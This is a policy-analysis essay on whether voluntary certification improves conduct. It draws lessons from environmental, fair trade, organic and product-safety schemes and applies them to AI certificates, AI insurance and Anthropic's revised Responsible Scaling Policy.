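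Potoski and Prakash's method assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to join ISO 14001. They defend this assumption by arguing that air pollution law mostly prescribes equipment and reporting, not emission levels. Government officials also decide whether a facility is out of compliance, and some of the officials they interviewed thought highly of ISO 14001. If officials gave certified facilities the benefit of the doubt, part of the improvement could come from more lenient judgments. A facility that follows the rules more often also doesn't necessarily pollute less.

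Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 did better than the early Responsible Care program because it required outside audits, though they had no direct evidence for this. Later results from Responsible Care count against the simple form of that explanation, because the trade association added similar audits without a visible effect. Companies that volunteer for ISO 14001 may be more willing to use what auditors find than companies whose trade association requires audits.

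How seriously a plant takes the standard also matters. Yin and Schmeidler, in *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, surveyed all American certificate holders and found that they implemented the standard in very different ways. Other researchers graded how thoroughly plants implemented it. Plants that implemented it well had better environmental performance, but neither certified plants as a whole nor those that implemented it badly differed significantly from uncertified plants. All certified plants held the same certificate, so a customer could not use it to tell which ones had implemented the standard well.

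Symbolic adoption of this kind need not involve fraud. A plant manager may write the required procedures, train staff for the auditor's visit and then let everyone return to their old habits. Similarly, an AI developer could require engineers to record a risk assessment before connecting a model to a new tool. If the engineers fill in the assessment after they have already decided to connect the tool, the records will still look complete.

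A certificate can also change what people do without delivering everything customers expect of it. In 2018, Carlos Oya, Florian Schaefer and Dafni Skalidou reviewed dozens of studies of farm certification in poorer countries. Certified farmers tended to get better prices and earn more from the certified crop, but their households' total incomes did not clearly rise, and hired workers' wages did not seem to improve. So someone who buys certified coffee to help the people who pick it may mostly be helping the farm's owner.

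### What separated the better schemes from the worse

| Scheme | How it checked members | Consequences in practice | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mainly self-description and users' complaints | Hardly any certificates revoked | Certified sites were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Detailed evaluation of applicants | Members needed a satisfactory complaints record | Certified sites looked better, possibly by chance |
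| Responsible Care before 2005 | Self-assessment | No expulsions in the first decade | Dirtier companies joined, and pollution fell no faster, but accidents may have declined |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Accredited outside auditors | Certification required for membership | No visible effect of the audits on emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors | Auditors return every year | Better compliance with the law, but wide differences between plants |

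The schemes without outside checks did worst at attracting trustworthy members, as the signalling condition predicts. But we can't tell from five cases which feature was responsible, because the schemes also covered different industries and researchers measured different things. The introduction of audits in 2005 comes closest to testing one feature alone, and it suggests that an outside audit of management systems isn't enough.

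King and Lenox think a scheme needs sanctions from informed outsiders. Their example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to inspect its own plants. The institute could report a plant to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom they cite, judged the institute highly successful. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies to watch than the chemical industry, and they competed less with each other, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success. Pollution audits in Gujarat, where a regulator could also act on an honest report, support King and Lenox's view.

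Publishing results should help in principle, because customers and campaigners can then punish a company that did badly, but the evidence for this is thinner. American chemical plants had to publish their toxic emissions throughout the period that King and Lenox studied, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and members still improved no faster than non-members. Publication probably works best when outsiders can easily compare companies and have some way to act on the comparison.

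### How people read seals and AI labels

Customers respond to seals. Edelman cites research on price-comparison websites in which sellers with a seal could charge more without losing customers. A seal can also backfire. In an online experiment with 757 consumers, people sceptical of web seals trusted the company behind a website less and felt less protected.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues studied certification labels for AI in 2023, through 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. A label raised people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about how well the system performed were harder to address.

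The survey's respondents considered hypothetical uses of AI, and they might pay less attention to a label when they actually choose a product. The survey also measured whether a label raises trust, not whether the trust is deserved. A lenient scheme with an attractive label might have raised trust just as much. The label's stronger effect at high stakes is therefore a concern, because a patient who relies on a misleading label has more to lose than someone choosing a film.

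### What AI companies can claim

Companies tend to claim somewhat more in their announcements than an auditor has established. Anthropic would need more than its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show a commitment to AI safety. It could point to outside tests of its models and to any releases it delayed or cancelled. Intetics promised its clients safe AI after obtaining the same certificate. It would need tests of the products it delivers to support that promise.

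A certificate also covers only what is within its scope. OpenAI's certificate, for example, is evidence of how the company manages ChatGPT, but not necessarily of how it manages models that only its staff can use.

The same certificate can be informative about one quality and nearly useless for another. Suppose half of all developers manage their AI well, and that 90% of these would pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, compared with 40% of the badly managed ones. If all of them apply, a certificate raises the chance that a developer is well managed from 50% to 69%. Now suppose half of all developers have a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The auditors don't have to test for this, so developers with such a model might pass 90% of the time and those without one 95%. The certificate then raises the chance that a developer has no such model from 50% to only 51%. The numbers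 are invented, but the two pass rates in the second example will stay close as long as a dangerous model doesn't stop a developer from passing.

The certificate also becomes less useful for comparing frontier developers as more of them obtain it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already hold it, so a customer can't use it to choose between them. It could still help a customer compare smaller suppliers, among whom it is less common. But the smaller suppliers that apply may mostly be those with large business customers who ask for certificates, and these aren't necessarily the safest.

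### Data that would settle the question

No published study appears to have compared the safety of certified and uncertified AI developers. To do so, researchers would need to measure the same outcome in both groups, such as the share of standard attacks that get past a product's safeguards or the number of serious incidents per million uses. Reported incidents alone could mislead, because a well-managed company may notice and report more of them. Researchers would also need results from before certification to tell whether certification improved safety or the certified developers were already safer. Finally, they would need the exact scope of each certificate and the names of applicants who failed or withdrew.

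The effect of certification would be easiest to measure for AI agents. The company behind AIUC-1 tests certified agents at least every three months, so it could publish each agent's results from its first test onward. A fall in successful attacks would suggest that agents improve under the scheme, but uncertified agents may be improving too, so someone would have to run the same tests on them. If more companies applied than the auditors could handle, the scheme's operator could choose at random which applicants went first and test both groups while the second waited. The difference between the groups would be a fair estimate of the scheme's effect.

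Such a study needs many products. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones failed a common test, researchers would need about 430 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With only a handful of frontier developers, comparing averages could not show whether certification makes them safer. Researchers would have to follow each company over time to find out whether an audit led it to fix a weakness, restrict a model or postpone a release it would otherwise have allowed.

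## When commercial reasons replace the safety purpose

A certificate can stop being useful to outsiders if the scheme behind it changes. In business-case drift, commercial reasons gradually replace the scheme's public purpose, until hardly anyone defends a requirement that costs members money.

A certification scheme can keep its safety purpose even when developers join for commercial reasons. Mueller and Yoo point out that market forces mostly decide whether companies adopt a voluntary standard. A scheme with no commercial appeal would therefore have few members. A developer that seeks a certificate only to win a hospital's business may still have to make its system safer in order to pass.

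### How to recognise drift

Drift can appear in the reasons people give for a standard, in its requirements and in the way companies use it.

| What changes | Evidence of drift | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Older documents justify the standard by the harm it prevents, newer ones mainly by sales and reputation | The newer documents address a different audience, such as purchasing managers |
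| Requirements | The owner loosens a rule that protects the public in order to win or keep members | The rule didn't work, or a better one replaced it |
| Use | Companies certify only what a contract demands, and buyers don't check what the certificate covers | Buyers ask for the certificate because certified suppliers have served them better |

Changes in a scheme's requirements are the strongest evidence that commercial reasons have replaced its safety purpose, because anyone can compare two editions of a text and a looser rule affects every member. Changes in how certification is used are the hardest to study, since most contracts are private. A scheme must also have had an earlier public purpose to drift from. California's SB 813 doesn't qualify, because it lost its safety standards in political bargaining before it became law, when the scheme didn't yet exist.

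### Fair trade coffee

Fair trade began as a way for small farmers to get a better price for their crops. Coffee labeled by Transfair USA, later renamed Fair Trade USA, went on sale in the United States in 1998. *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (Jaffee and Howard, 2010) examines how large companies responded to standards that threatened their profit margins and usual practices. *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Jaffee and Howard, 2016) follows the American labels through a later split.

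| Rule | Before | After | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchases | A company had to buy at least 5% of a commodity on fair trade terms | No minimum by 2000 | Starbucks, which joined with less than 1% of its coffee |
| Guaranteed coffee price | $1.26 a pound in 1988 | Increases fell behind inflation, leaving the price worth 96 cents in real terms by 2014 | Coffee buyers |
| Who may grow the coffee | Small farmers | Plantations as well, under Fair Trade USA's own rules from 2011 | Large buyers, plantation owners and possibly plantation workers |

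A standard can become looser even if nobody relaxes it. For example, the international fair trade body raised the guaranteed price several times, but farmers' costs and consumer prices rose faster.

Jaffee and Howard say that licensing deals with companies such as Starbucks, Dole and Nestlé drove the growth in sales and the expansion into plantation crops. Campaigners wanted these deals too, and had publicly pressed Starbucks to sell fair trade coffee. But small companies that sold only fair trade products complained that Starbucks got the same label for a token purchase. By 2011, nearly all of these small companies had left Transfair. Their departure probably made it easier to loosen the standards further, because the members most likely to object had gone.

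Transfair's structure also made change easier. Small producers now hold four of the 11 board seats at the international body, but they had none at Transfair, the American certifier, where the chief executive had considerable power. In 2011, the American certifier broke away from the international body and opened certification to plantations for every crop. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, argued that the existing rules shut out hired plantation workers, whom he called "the poorest of the poor". Critics expected large buyers to switch from cooperatives to plantations.

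By 2012 American shoppers could find four fair trade labels, and Fair Trade USA's three rivals were stricter in many respects, so the split hadn't simply led to a race to the bottom. The Small Producers' Symbol, which Latin American farmers' organisations own, excluded plantations, set higher minimum prices and required buyers to increase their purchases to 25% of their total volume. But it had only nine licensed companies in 2014. Jaffee and Howard observe that stricter labels tended to be smaller.

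### Organic food

American organic rules are part of federal law, so companies that wanted looser rules had to persuade officials or Congress. The Department of Agriculture's first proposal, in 1997, could have allowed genetically engineered crops, irradiation and sewage sludge. It drew more than 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile, and the final rule banned all three. The national standard took effect in 2002, replacing differing state and regional standards. According to Howard, many social scientists and people in the organic movement had predicted that a national standard would draw in larger companies.

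In 2005 a federal court agreed with Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer from Maine, that the law did not permit synthetic ingredients in processed food labelled organic. Later that year Congress changed the law to permit them, with the support of the Organic Trade Association, whose members included large food companies. This fits the pattern of drift better than most changes in fair trade do, because an industry group asked for a looser rule and got it within months. The association could reply that many products already contained synthetic ingredients such as baking powder, and that banning them would have reduced demand for organic crops.

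The rules later became stricter in at least one case. In 2007 the Department of Agriculture let brewers use ordinary hops in organic beer because organic hops were scarce. Hop growers objected that nobody would plant organic hops while brewers could use ordinary ones, and from 2013 brewers had to use organic hops. An exemption can therefore be reversed if the people it harms know about it and can challenge it.

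### Did looser rules help more people?

Rice's argument is a serious one, because a strict label that covers a few cooperatives may do less good than a mild one that covers thousands of plantations. Jaffee and Howard accept that a weaker certificate can have a large effect if it covers enough production. Fair trade sales worldwide grew from less than $1 billion in 2001 to more than $7 billion just over a decade later. *Where now fair trade* (Doherty, 2013) cites strong evidence that the movement's market-oriented approach explains this success, along with many warnings that the movement could lose its standards to the companies it works with.

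Farmers benefit only from what they sell on fair trade terms. In 2011, organisations of small producers sold just 31% of their harvests that way because demand was too low. Certifying plantations as well would give the same buyers more coffee to choose from. In a 2015 study of Central American coffee cooperatives, the economists Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet found that as more farmers got certified, each sold less at the higher price, until the average gain barely covered the cost of certification.

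The result for plantation workers is also unclear. Both the American and the international rules require plantations to respect basic labour rights and pay at least the national minimum wage, and part of the price goes into a fund for workers. These rules should help workers whose employers had ignored the law. Yet the 2018 review of farm certification by Oya and colleagues found no clear improvement in hired workers' wages. The defence is right that looser rules let in more people, but there is little evidence that those people became much better off.

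The equivalent for AI would be a scheme that relaxes its tests so that hundreds of developers join. This could do good if most of them had previously tested nothing, but it would do little to reduce catastrophic risk if the relaxed tests no longer caught the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

### When responsible behaviour pays

Drift would be harmless if the responsible choice were always the profitable one. In 2010 Archie Carroll and Kareem Shabana reviewed research on the *business case* for corporate responsibility. Its supporters say that responsible companies cut costs and risks, gain a competitive advantage, protect their reputations and find solutions that benefit both the company and society. Carroll and Shabana accepted that such gains exist but found that they depend on circumstances, such as whether customers know and care about what a company has done. They preferred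 a broad version of the business case, which counts indirect and long-term benefits, to a narrow one that counts only immediate profit.

The broad version is probably more accurate but harder to disprove. A manager who wants to keep an expensive safety test can say it will one day protect the company's reputation, and one who wants to drop it can say no customer has ever asked about it.

In a statistical review of 251 studies, Joshua Margolis, Hillary Elfenbein and James Walsh found an average correlation of only about 0.13 between companies' social and financial performance. Earlier profits predicted later good behaviour at least as strongly as good behaviour predicted later profits, so part of the correlation may arise because rich companies can afford to behave well.

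In *The Market for Virtue* (2005), the political scientist David Vogel argues that responsible conduct is profitable for some companies, on some issues, in some circumstances. A famous clothing brand has much more reason to worry about a scandal at a supplier's factory than a company that sells unbranded cloth to other manufacturers. Responsible companies can therefore prosper beside irresponsible ones for years without driving them out of business.

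If Vogel is right, drift should weaken some rules more than others, because members will keep the rules that also serve them and push to loosen those that mainly protect other people. An AI scheme could keep strong rules on customers' data, which business buyers care about, while its rules on biological weapons became weaker. Its owner could still truthfully say that most of the standard was as strict as before.

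### Insurers that paid for the tests

Commercial interest has also supported safety for long periods. In the 1890s, American fire insurers were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. They funded William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, to open the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. If Merrill approved a dangerous switch, the insurers who paid him could lose money on the resulting fires.

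Manufacturers later took over paying for the tests, so UL now has the usual conflict of interest. But it has protections that many schemes lack. Its standards are public, its staff inspect factories without warning, and electrical inspectors and retailers often insist on its mark or an equivalent.

Insurers still pay for car safety tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which they founded in 1959. The institute has published ratings from its own crash tests since 1995. It buys most of the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't send it specially prepared ones. In the institute's own research, drivers of cars with the top rating in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Safer drivers choosing safer cars may explain some of that difference, although the researchers adjusted for several such factors.

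The institute also had a reason to make its tests harder once most cars passed. In 2012 it began driving cars into a barrier that struck only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side. Only three of the first 11 models did acceptably well. Manufacturers responded by strengthening their cars, but some did so mainly on the side that the institute tested. When the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs rated good on the driver's side, only one did equally well. The institute then started rating the passenger side too.

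In both cases, the organisations that paid for accidents also paid for the testing, so a lenient test would have cost them money. They also shared the cost of testing, which mattered because a car insurer that paid for crash tests alone would also have been helping its competitors. The incentive isn't perfect, since safer products eventually lead to lower premiums, but an insurer still gains while claims fall faster than premiums.

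### Are AI insurers in the same position?

For ordinary losses, AI insurers' commercial interests come fairly close to matching the safety purpose. An insurer has to pay claims when a covered company's AI agent issues mistaken refunds or leaks customers' files, and better testing would reduce those claims. AIUC, which tests agents and sells the insurance, is in roughly this position.

Catastrophes are different because an insurance policy has a limit. Suppose an insurer covers an AI developer for up to $50 million per incident, and an extra test would cost $100,000 a year and halve the risk of both leaks and catastrophes. (These figures are invented.)

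| | Leaks | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number per year without the test | 3 | 0.001 |
| Damage from each | $200,000 | $10 billion |
| Most the insurer pays for each | $200,000 | $50 million |
| Insurer's yearly saving from the test | $300,000 | $25,000 |
| Society's yearly saving from the test | $300,000 | $5 million |

The insurer would pay for the test to prevent leaks. If the test prevented only catastrophes, the insurer would recover only a quarter of what it spent, so it would refuse to pay, even though society would gain 50 times the test's cost.

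Insurers have another reason to be cautious about AI, which is that a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of clients in the same week. Car crashes mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict next year's claims quite well. An insurer that fears simultaneous AI claims can exclude them from its policies, which is usually cheaper than learning how to prevent the losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses these exclusions has no financial reason to test for the excluded harms.

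A law could bring AI insurers and developers closer to the position of the fire insurers. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, up to a combined total of many billions of dollars, so each has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. A similar rule would give frontier developers a reason to want strict audits of their competitors. But a catastrophe could exhaust even a very large pool, and a developer might still accept a small risk of bankruptcy for a chance to lead the industry.

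### How ISO/IEC 42001 is sold

ISMS.online, which sells software to help companies prepare for certification, presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to build trust and embed accountability, and as a "reputational strategy". It tells companies that early adopters will find it easier to enter European markets, while latecomers may have to make expensive changes under pressure from customers. These commercial reasons don't show that companies' motives for adopting the standard have changed, because it is only a few years old and companies have had commercial reasons to adopt it from the start.

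A survey by the vendor, ISMS.online, found that the share of organisations requiring the certificate from their suppliers rose from 1% to 28% in a year. ISMS.online benefits if companies believe this, and the figure is hard to accept at face value. Few suppliers held the certificate in 2025, so if more than a quarter of organisations had insisted on it, many would have struggled to find a supplier. Some respondents may have meant that they ask about the certificate or prefer suppliers who have it. The survey is reasonable evidence that interest is growing, but it doesn't reliably show how many contracts depend on the certificate.

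Demand from buyers could help or harm, depending on what they check. A bank that reads the scope statement and asks about recent nonconformities gives its supplier a reason to take the audit seriously. If the bank only wants a certificate number on a form, symbolic adoption is enough to satisfy it, which encourages suppliers to get the cheapest certificate with the narrowest scope. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing tender documents with the certificates that suppliers submitted, but no published study appears to have done so.

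ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its first edition, so there is no evidence yet that its requirements are loosening. The first revision will be a better test of whether commercial pressure weakens them. The requirement to assess a system's effects on people outside the company could be at risk, because those people don't pay for certificates.

### Anthropic's revised policy

The clearest recent case of looser wording in AI safety is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own commitment on how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Nobody issues a certificate for following the policy, and Anthropic can change it. It still matters to certification because 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks and because auditors may have to check developers against rules that the developers wrote.

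The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains what else changed.

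| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready in time | Pause, with an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Protection against theft of models by states | Anthropic would need it at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
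| Public account of overall risk | No regular report of this kind | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A published list of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the revision. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

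Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the case studies of other industries' standards in 2023, led the revision as an Anthropic employee. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". He worries that burdensome rules with small benefits divert safety staff from more important work, tempt people to follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety in general. He doesn't value profit for its own sake. Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pause.

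Critics were angriest about the breach of trust. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, although the policy always allowed revisions. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He still thinks dropping a promise openly is better than quietly breaking it later.

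Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, mainly because of the new reports. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic also largely assesses itself, since a Risk Report needs outside review only in narrow circumstances.

By the test of requirements, this looks partly like drift. Anthropic removed a burdensome rule that protected the public, and it openly cites competition as a reason. But nobody has shown that customers or investors asked for the change, and the company kept its existing safeguards. The reasons are harder to judge, because Anthropic argues that falling behind would make AI more dangerous by leaving the lead to less careful companies. That may be true, but by the same argument almost any concession to competition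 could count as a safety measure, so outsiders should give more weight to what the company does than to its stated reasons.

Anthropic's record since February is mixed but better than the critics might have expected. The company aimed to build an internal method for getting past its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as the outside testers it pays to try. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can motivate a company, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

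On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is moving technical staff to safety and security work in the meantime. Its chief executive called the delays costly and said that no particular danger had prompted the six-week delay. The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

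A company that had wholly replaced safety with commercial aims would be unlikely to pause a model's release, as Anthropic did. But it's hard to tell how much the pause went against Anthropic's commercial interest, because its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei openly uses commercial incentives to spread safety practices. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect.

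This can work for practices that recruits and customers notice and value. It does much less to support a year-long pause while a competitor takes the customers, which is the situation the old pledge was meant for. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would decide at the time whether to accept that loss of customers.
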